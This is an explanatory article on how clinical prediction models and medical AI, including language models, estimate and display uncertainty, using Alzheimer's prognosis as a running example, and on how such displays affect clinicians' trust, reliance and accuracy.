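# Showing model uncertainty to clinicians: effects on trust and decisions, with the case of Alzheimer's prognosis tools

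## Clinical predictions, confidence and trust

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, test results and scans, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. British general practitioners use one called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease before deciding whether to prescribe statins. Another, CRASH, estimates the risk of death or severe disability six months after a head injury. A model may be a regression equation with a handful of inputs or a neural network trained on images. Most return a single number. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, describe most diagnostic AI systems as black boxes that give a yes-or-no output or a risk score without an explanation.

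In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman comes to a memory clinic with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that falls short of dementia and progresses in only some patients. The clinic's software combines her memory tests with a brain scan and gives a 70% risk of dementia within three years. Her doctor has to decide whether to order more tests and what to tell her. How much the doctor should rely on the 70% depends first on what kind of number it is.

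### Risk, model confidence and the uncertainty around a risk

Interpreted as a risk, the 70% means that about 70 of 100 people with the same age, test scores and scan measurements will develop dementia within three years. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, point out that a patient has no single risk of her own, because she belongs to countless groups. This is known as the reference class problem. Adding a genetic test to the model, for example, changes the group and therefore the risk.

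Many AI classifiers instead sort cases into categories. A program that sorts scans into "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and returns the label with the higher score. That higher score is the model's confidence. A confidence of 0.95 in "healthy" therefore means high confidence but a low risk of Alzheimer's. There is also no guarantee that seven in ten of the scans with a score of 0.7 for Alzheimer's come from people who have the disease.

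The risk estimate itself is also uncertain. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, for whom the CRASH model estimates a 59% risk of a bad outcome, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval indicates how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients. The risk is high across that whole range, so a doctor can still use the estimate. An interval from 8.1% to 89.1% around a similar estimate would be of little use.

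Sometimes the uncertainty changes the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation gives a risk of 5.1%, so he would choose the biopsy, but averaging over all the values that the data allow gives 4.7%, which is below his threshold. They also include an account by a relative of a patient with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, whose consultant had spoken of a "70% chance of survival". The relative now wonders how reliable the figure was, and thinks that an interval around it might have led to different treatment. Riley and colleagues want models to supply intervals as a rule, but they don't ask doctors to give them to every patient, since many people already find a single risk hard to interpret.

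### Calibration

A predicted risk of 70% is only useful if about 70% of patients given that prediction develop the condition. This match between predicted probability and observed frequency is called calibration, and it can be checked by counting outcomes. As an example with invented figures, suppose two tools each estimated the three-year risk of dementia for the same 1,000 patients, and the clinic counted the cases three years later.

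| Risk given by the tool | Patients given that risk | Dementia cases, tool A | Dementia cases, tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 41 (10%) | 72 (18%) |
| 30% | 300 | 88 (29%) | 99 (33%) |
| 50% | 150 | 77 (51%) | 68 (45%) |
| 70% | 100 | 69 (69%) | 50 (50%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 31 (62%) |

Tool A is well calibrated. When tool B gives a risk of 70%, the actual risk is 50%. Its high predictions are too high and its lowest are too low, which statisticians call overconfidence. Both tools predicted 320 cases in total and 320 occurred, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed tool B's errors. Real models become miscalibrated in similar ways when they are used on new patients. Riley and colleagues reproduce one test of a breast cancer model in which women with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk somewhere between about 25% and 45%.

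Calibration alone has limited value. A tool that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 32% would be perfectly calibrated if 320 of them had the outcome, but it would not distinguish patients at higher risk from those at lower risk. Calibration is also a property of groups, and as Barreñada and colleagues stress, it does not show how uncertain one person's estimate is.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

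Two patients with identical values on every predictor in the best possible model can still have different outcomes. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about what the best possible model would be, and Barreñada and colleagues divide it into three types by cause. Estimation uncertainty arises because developers have data from a limited number of patients. Model uncertainty arises because they choose one type of model and one set of predictors from many defensible options. Applicability uncertainty arises because the clinic that uses the tool may measure things differently from the hospitals that supplied the data, or see different people.

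To find out how much each cause matters, they trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They used synthetic data generated from real patients for training, then applied every model to the same 100 real patients. When the models differed only in their training sample of 400 patients, the middle 95% of risk estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. With samples of 10,000, the span shrank to 4 points. When the type of model, the measurement definitions and the source hospital also varied, the span was 46 points with the small samples and 39 with the large ones. At the usual 10% threshold for specialist surgery, an average of 11% of the large-sample models would have led to a different decision for a patient than the majority did. The usual measure of performance did not reveal this variation, because the average model ranked a patient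 with cancer above a patient without it in 92% or 93% of pairs, whatever the source of variation.

So an interval on a screen can itself be too narrow. The one that CRASH prints reflects estimation uncertainty alone, which is the part that a larger sample cures. (How developers calculate intervals, and which sources of doubt each method captures, is a technical subject of its own.)

The doctor in the memory clinic should respond differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the 70% is based on thousands of patients much like this one, the remaining uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, and running a second model on the same data will not reduce it. It is sensible to plan for both outcomes and keep the patient under review. A new kind of test could still help, because it would place her in a narrower group. If she were 52 and nearly all the patients in the training data were over 65, the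 uncertainty would be largely epistemic, and the doctor should give the number less weight. Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the uncertainty falls on each side of the threshold for action. A split of 60 to 40 might justify gathering more information, and a very uncertain estimate might justify leaving the model out of the decision. The basic argument for displaying more than the number is that "70%" alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is larger.

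### Trust, reliance, decision confidence and accuracy

Whether displaying uncertainty helps depends on how the doctor responds. Trust is the belief that a system is competent and dependable, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating, for instance from 1 to 5. Hekler and Buettner distinguish trust from trustworthiness, meaning the properties that make a system deserve trust. A display can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy.

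Reliance is what the doctor does with the advice. The cleanest way to measure it is to have doctors answer alone, show them the advice, let them answer again and count the changes. Counting how often doctors agree with the advice is a weaker measure, since they may have reached the same view without it. Decision confidence is how sure doctors say they are of their own decision, again on a rating scale, and it can rise while decisions get worse. Measuring accuracy requires an outside standard, such as a biopsy, the judgment of an expert panel or, for a forecast, the patient's eventual outcome.

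The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that distinguished correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, and in some of the studies it also lowered trust or decision confidence. This suggests that doctors may sense a problem with the advice and still perform worse.

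Advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can follow or reject it, which makes four outcomes. A recent experiment supplies numbers for all of them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could then revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The revealing decisions are those in which either the physician's first answer or the model's was right, and the other wrong:

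| | Physician followed the advice | Physician rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong (171 decisions) | 110: error corrected | 61: under-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right (48 decisions) | 17: over-reliance | 31: bad advice resisted |

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is likely to be right and low where it is likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), which reports a trial with 72 physicians, describes this as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. In the table, perfectly calibrated trust would leave only the 110-type and 31-type decisions. A general increase in trust instead moves decisions from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so doctors correct more of their own errors but also accept more of the system's.

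Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. The counts imply that the model was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher if they had always followed it. If they had followed it only when it was right, they would have reached 94%. A signal that marks the model's likely errors could therefore raise accuracy from about 87.5% to at most 94%.

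This experiment suggests that a reassuring cue increases physicians' reliance on both good and bad advice. When physicians judged that a citation supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice in 76.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These groups are small, and the comparison was not randomised because the physicians rated the citations themselves.

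### Experiments with wrong advice

Hospitals generally rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically, and several experiments have tested for it by deliberately giving doctors incorrect advice.

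*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial for which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians the recommendations were free of errors, and for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of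 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average also includes the three error-free cases. If the second group did as well as the first on those, its loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large. The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by now, but its age matters little to the result because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

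In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked whether doctors would notice from experience that an AI was wrong. They recruited self-described doctors online and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed a control question, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. Half the patients were labelled, supposedly by an AI, as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with it and 20% without it, whichever label they carried.

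The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer was zero.

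In the first experiment, trust measured by questionnaire did not predict reliance. Participants rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not follow its labels measurably more than those who rated it lower. A study that reports only that a display raised or lowered trust ratings has therefore not shown that the display changed any decision.

The doctors had no patient histories and no medical knowledge that applied, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may have been reasonable under those conditions. The doctors' effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because they had seen 60 outcomes before giving them.

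Experience with real cases offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, after ten cases in which it was always right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more favourable results from a randomised trial, in which 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings went from wrong to right and only 32 lost accuracy. However, a tool that seldom errs should do little harm overall, so these totals do not show how pathologists behave when it is wrong.

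### What different kinds of evidence can establish

None of these experiments on wrong advice tested whether a display of uncertainty would have helped. Researchers have studied that question in several ways. They can use decision theory to calculate the most that a confidence signal could add for an ideal user, given what the clinician already knows. Randomised experiments with written cases or stored images can show whether a display changes decisions and, because the right answer is known in advance, whether it improves them. However, the participants have no patient in front of them and often face more errors than a working tool would make. Interviews and surveys reveal what clinicians want and how they interpret a display, but the gap that Vinas and colleagues found between ratings and choices suggests that stated preferences may not predict behaviour.

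Even a good experiment may measure the wrong thing. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often don't show when a tool is useful to clinicians. A memory-clinic doctor has to decide on tests, follow-up and what to say, and a better prediction of who will develop dementia is only one part of those decisions. Studies of tools in hospital use come closest to the real task, but staffing, training and the tool itself may all change at once, which can make it hard to isolate the effect of the display. Dementia forecasts are also hard to evaluate because the outcome takes years to appear.

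## How a model's uncertainty is calculated

An uncertainty figure on a clinician's screen can come from several calculations, which don't all measure the same thing. Some rescale a score the model already produces. Others compare the answers of many versions of the model, or use the size of the model's errors on earlier patients. Language models need their own methods because their answers are text.

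### A classifier's output probability

A neural network that sorts patients into categories computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a patient's logits are 3 for Alzheimer's disease, 1 for mild cognitive impairment and 0 for healthy. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model's confidence in Alzheimer's disease is 84.4%.

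This arithmetic does not ensure that 84% of such predictions are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the large networks of the time were usually overconfident. They suggested that this happens because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by raising its confidence in them. During one stage of training, the error rate of one of their image classifiers on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate.

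A model's average confidence can also be close to its accuracy even when its confidence scores don't help doctors spot its mistakes. In *Alzheimer's Disease Classification Confidence of Individuals using Deep Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Alausa, Sanchez-Bornot and colleagues trained a network to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's, using brain scans, cognitive tests and other data from 559 participants. The network was right 84% of the time, and its average confidence was 81%. But it averaged 78% confidence for false negatives and only 67% for true positives, so a doctor could not have used the score to spot missed cases.

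A softmax probability mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, because it is moderate when patients with similar data had different diagnoses. It comes from a single network with fixed weights, so it does not show how much the patient's classification would change with another, equally defensible network.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of how far confidence departs from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

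ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. An invented example with 100 predictions and three bins gives the following:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 13 (65%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 75% | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
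| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 42 (84%) | 11 points | 5.5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the gaps cannot cancel out.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the evaluator draws the bins and is sensitive to small test sets. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score penalises a model that gives every patient the same probability.

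### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training by dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k and pₖ is its corrected probability. With T = 2, the patient's logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. With T = 0.5, the confidence in "Alzheimer's" rises to 98%. The order of the categories never changes, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

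To choose T, developers find the value that makes the known diagnoses most probable in a calibration set, a group of patients they did not use for training. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox for whether probabilities vary too much or too little. It also points out that with a small calibration set, the model can happen to classify every patient correctly, in which case the best-fitting temperature goes to zero and every confidence goes to 100%. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

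That safeguard has a drawback, because some medical models are underconfident. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports fitted temperatures below 1 for three networks that classify cervical cell samples. Temperature scaling improved their Brier scores by 35% to 53% and left accuracy unchanged. The networks were probably underconfident because training had oversampled the rare categories.

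Alausa and colleagues also varied the temperature. At T = 2, their network's average confidence was higher for correct classifications (84% for true positives and 78% for true negatives) than for errors (69% and 72%). This is weak evidence because average confidence for true positives was 80%, 67%, 94%, 84% and 69% at temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which looks more like noise than a steady effect. About half of the 1,089 test cases were also synthetic, made by interpolating between real participants.

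Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence scores as a whole and adds no information about individual patients, so it cannot identify which patients the model is most likely to be wrong about. In a two-category classifier, the patient with the lowest confidence before scaling still has the lowest confidence afterwards.

### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. Developers average the models' probabilities to get a prediction and use the disagreement among them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For example, five models might estimate one patient's risk of dementia at 66%, 69%, 71%, 71% and 73%, and another patient's at 25%, 50%, 90%, 90% and 95%. The average is 70% for both patients, but the second prediction has higher epistemic uncertainty because the models disagree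 more.

One way to divide the uncertainty into its two types is to use entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. For two outcomes, it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 0.88 bits for both patients. The aleatoric part is the average of the five networks' separate entropies, and the rest is epistemic. The epistemic part is about 0.002 bits for the first patient and 0.27 bits, nearly a third of the total, for the second.

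A Bayesian neural network reaches a similar result with one model. Each weight in the network has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the software makes many predictions with weights drawn from those distributions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on during prediction makes each run behave like a slightly different network. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (Fan, 2025) reports that Bayesian networks often require training from scratch and ensembles require training several models, while dropout requires only repeated runs of one model, although these slow down each prediction.

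Disagreement within an ensemble reflects only the ways its developers let the models differ. Five networks with the same design and the same training patients can agree on a wrong prediction. When Barreñada and colleagues trained their ovarian tumour models on large samples, most of the disagreement came from the type of model, the measurement definitions and the source hospital, sources of disagreement that an ensemble of near-identical models would have missed.

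### Bootstrap intervals around a patient's risk

The bootstrap estimates how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which people happened to be in the developers' dataset. If the dataset has 500 patients, the developers draw 500 at random, returning each one before the next draw, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. They rebuild the model, including the choice of predictors, on this sample and calculate the patient's risk. They repeat this 1,000 times to get 1,000 estimates, then remove the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range of the remaining estimates is a 95% interval.

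Riley and colleagues use this method to show the effect of sample size. They built two models of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one with data from 40,830 patients and the other with data from 500, of whom 35 had died. The smaller model estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide for a doctor to know whether the risk was fairly low or very high.

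The bootstrap works with any type of model, but rebuilding a large neural network thousands of times takes a lot of computation. For a standard regression model such as CRASH, a formula gives an interval directly from the uncertainty of the model's coefficients. A Bayesian regression instead produces a probability distribution for each patient's risk. Riley and colleagues describe a Bayesian model that Fanconi and colleagues built to predict which cancer patients will need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi and colleagues suggested getting more information about any patient whose interval included 20%, the threshold for high risk. They also found that predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups.

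That finding illustrates part of Riley and colleagues' case for calculating uncertainty even when patients don't see it. An average measure of performance can hide a group for which the model has little data. Intervals also help the journals, regulators and guideline committees that judge models. Many models need such scrutiny, as a review of 606 prognostic models for Covid-19 rated 545 at high risk of bias. Riley and colleagues also argue that a doctor should have an answer ready when a patient asks how sure the estimate is.

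If the original data do not represent the clinic's patients, the estimate and its interval may both be unreliable. If a prediction is miscalibrated, its interval describes the uncertainty around the wrong number. Most existing tools return only a single risk, without the information or models a hospital would need to calculate an interval, such as the 1,000 bootstrap models. The hospital can instead check the tool on its own patients and report, for example, that between 78 and 100 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 80% had a recurrence of breast cancer. That range is the same for everyone with that prediction, whatever their age or other characteristics.

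Some researchers also worry that uncertain numbers make patients more anxious and less trusting of their doctors. What an interval means also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues give the example of a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might want more tests because the risk could be as high as 10%.

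A bootstrap interval reflects estimation uncertainty and, if the developers reselect the predictors in each bootstrap sample, some model uncertainty. It does not include uncertainty about the patient's own outcome. An interval from 68% to 72% means the risk estimate is stable, but about 30 in 100 such patients will not develop the condition.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sizes an interval from the errors that a finished model made on earlier patients. Suppose a model forecasts a patient's score on a 30-point memory and thinking test two years ahead. The clinic has 19 past patients whom the developers did not use for training, and it compares each forecast with the actual score. The errors, ignoring their direction and sorted by size, are:

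0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3, 3.6, **4.0**, 6.5

For a 90% target, the clinic adds 1 to the number of past errors and multiplies the result by 0.9, rounding up if the product is not a whole number. With 19 past errors, this gives (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the clinic uses the 18th smallest error, which is 4 points. The model forecasts a score of 22 for a new patient, so her interval is 22 ± 4, or 18 to 26.

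The new patient's error will bring the total to 20. If nothing distinguishes her from the other 19 patients in advance, her error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, of landing in the first 18 places, which would make it no larger than the present 18th error. This argument holds for any type of model and any distribution of errors, so even a poor model gets valid intervals, but they are wide. For a 95% target, the clinic would need to use the 19th error, and the interval would widen to 15.5–28.5. A 99% target would require a 20th past error, so 19 patients are too few.

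The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the past patients and the new one is equally likely. This assumption holds if all 20 patients are drawn at random from the same population, but fails if the clinic begins to see younger patients, replaces its scanner or starts prescribing a drug that slows decline.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose that 800 of the next 1,000 patients decline slowly and 200 decline fast. If the intervals contain the true score for 97% of the slow group and 62% of the fast group, they contain 776 + 124 = 900 scores, or 90% of the total. But a fast-declining patient's interval has only a 62% chance of containing her true score, and tests on high-risk Alzheimer's patients have found failures of this kind. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they can identify the groups in advance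 and have enough past patients in each. The basic method gives everyone the same 4 points either way, but developers can also widen the interval for patients whose scores look harder to predict.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past patients the clinic might have used. With a set of 19, the true coverage has about a one-in-twelve chance of being below 80%, but with 1,000 it would nearly always be within 2 or 3 percentage points of 90%.

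For a classifier, the same method produces a set of possible diagnoses. The error for each past patient is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the 18th smallest of 19 errors is 0.8, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For the patient with corrected probabilities of 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, the set would be "Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment".

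Conformal prediction builds its intervals from actual errors, so they include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but cannot separate them. A wide interval therefore does not show whether more training data would help. Conformal intervals are meant to contain a patient's future score, while bootstrap intervals are for a risk. Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so the clinic has no past errors in risk from which to build a conformal interval.

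### Confidence estimates from language models

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues asked nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). The typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 51% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% would be chance.

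The same study tested token probability, the probability that the model computed for the letter of its chosen answer. This was higher for the correct answer in 71% to 87% of pairs and did better than stated confidence in every model. However, some companies do not make token probabilities available, and the measure suits multiple-choice questions better than free text. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, illustrate the problem with free text using a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model produced in five pieces, or tokens. The first had a low probability, but the other four followed almost automatically from it, which raised the average to 75%.

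More recent models state better-calibrated numbers. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
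| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, though 100 questions per specialty is a small sample for this measure. These results contradict the earlier study less than they seem to, because a low ECE does not show how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of zero if it stated 90% confidence in every answer.

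Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much its answers agree. *Calibrated?* (2026) describes a version for questions with four options. The software collects ten answers, shuffling the options each time, and calculates the entropy H of the answers. Confidence is 1 − H / log 4, which is 1 if all ten answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly. If eight answers choose one option and two choose another, the confidence is 0.64. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that confidence calculated from repeated answers was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated, but took more computing. No wording of the request for stated confidence helped consistently.

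Agreement can still be misleading. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that confidence based on agreement was too high in o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models on problems they often got wrong. Ren and colleagues describe one cause. If the only symptom is a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that saw flu most often in training may answer "flu" every time. Agreement measures only how much the model's answers vary, so confidence is high even when the model repeats the same wrong answer.

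Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on 583 cases, revealing each case in stages from a single sentence or exchange to the full record. Agreement was the best guide to which diagnoses were correct on cases from licensing exams, where stated confidence did poorly, but stated confidence did better than the other methods on doctor-patient dialogues. A hospital would therefore have to test a method on its own type of case before displaying the result.

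They also argue that a diagnosis can be correct without enough information to justify it. Their method retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and has the model check which the patient has reported, denied or not mentioned. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave "appendicitis" a confidence of 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms were missing.

Developers can also have other models score an answer. The evidence for this method is weaker, and the most direct warning comes from outside medicine. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. In one set of results on the science questions, repeated answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Models from different companies also made the same confident errors more often than chance would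 explain, so a second model's agreement is not independent evidence. *Confidence Is Not Probability* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether developers can rely on another model's labels when they check clinical summaries for errors.

### Patients who differ from the training data

All these methods estimate normal error from past cases, and they can fail when new patients differ from those cases. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs in X-rays from one hospital system. They fitted temperatures on only 202 images from that system, then tested the result on X-rays from another. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE and did not consistently improve calibration at the new hospital. Average confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and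 condition, for instance from 72% to 76%, because all four temperatures were below 1 and such a temperature raises every confidence score.

The study also shows that a network can have a low average calibration error and still be very confident when it is wrong. For collapsed lung, one network had an ECE of 0.022 at the new hospital before scaling, but its average confidence when it was wrong was 83%.

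Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples with different stains. Averaging several models in an ensemble improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. For single models, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set helped most. Improving calibration on changed images often made it worse on familiar ones, so a developer may have to choose between them.

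Bootstrap intervals usually widen for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, which is a useful warning. But every bootstrap model is fitted to data from the same original patients. If a regression assumes that risk rises steadily with age and the data include nobody under 65, each of the 1,000 models extends that line to a 52-year-old, and the interval does not account for the possibility that the line is wrong. A basic conformal interval is the same width for everyone, so the 52-year-old also gets 4 points either way, although the 90% guarantee may no longer apply to her.

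Missing information causes a similar problem in language models. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam, 2026) made 500 medical questions more ambiguous or removed the correct option. Accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the models' confidence did not fall to match, and some models still answered confidently when no correct option was available. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that models gave patients unlike any in their training data the same confidence score as textbook cases.

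Fan treats this as a separate type, distributional uncertainty, which requires checking whether the patient resembles the training data. One way to check is to train a second network to compress and reconstruct patient records. The network reconstructs records well when they resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the patient's record does not. This check could flag the 52-year-old even if every model in an ensemble estimated her risk at 70%.

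## How uncertainty is shown on the screen

Once developers have estimated how uncertain a prediction is, they have to choose how to show this uncertainty to clinicians. They can use a number, a word, a colour or a drawing, but each leaves out part of the estimate.

### One forecast in nine displays

Suppose a 70-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment scores 25 on a 30-point test of memory and thinking. A model forecasts that he will score 22 in two years. Based on the model's past errors, his possible scores form a bell curve around 22, with a 90% chance of a score between 18 and 26. His clinic arranges help at home for patients who score below 20, and according to the curve, he has a 20% chance of scoring that low.

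| Display | What the doctor sees | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "20% chance of scoring below 20" | How likely he is to need help | How far he might fall |
| Verbal label | "Unlikely to score below 20" | The general message | Whether the chance is 5% or 35% |
| Traffic light | Green (amber starts at 25%) | No action needed now | That he is close to amber |
| Error bar | A point at 22 and a line from 18 to 26 | That a score below 20 is possible | That 22 is much more likely than 18 |
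| Shaded band over time | A line falling from 25 to 22, inside a band that widens to 18–26 | The pace of decline | The chance of a score below 20 |
| Dot plot | 20 dots along the scale, 4 of them below 20 | The 20% chance and the shape of the curve | Outcomes with a chance well under 5% |
| Icon array | 100 small figures, 20 of them coloured | The 20% chance, as a number of people | How far he might fall |
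| Faded or blurred mark | "22" in pale grey | That the forecast is uncertain | How many points it could be out by |
| Heat map | His brain scan with some regions in red | Where the model had trouble reading the scan | What that does to the forecast |

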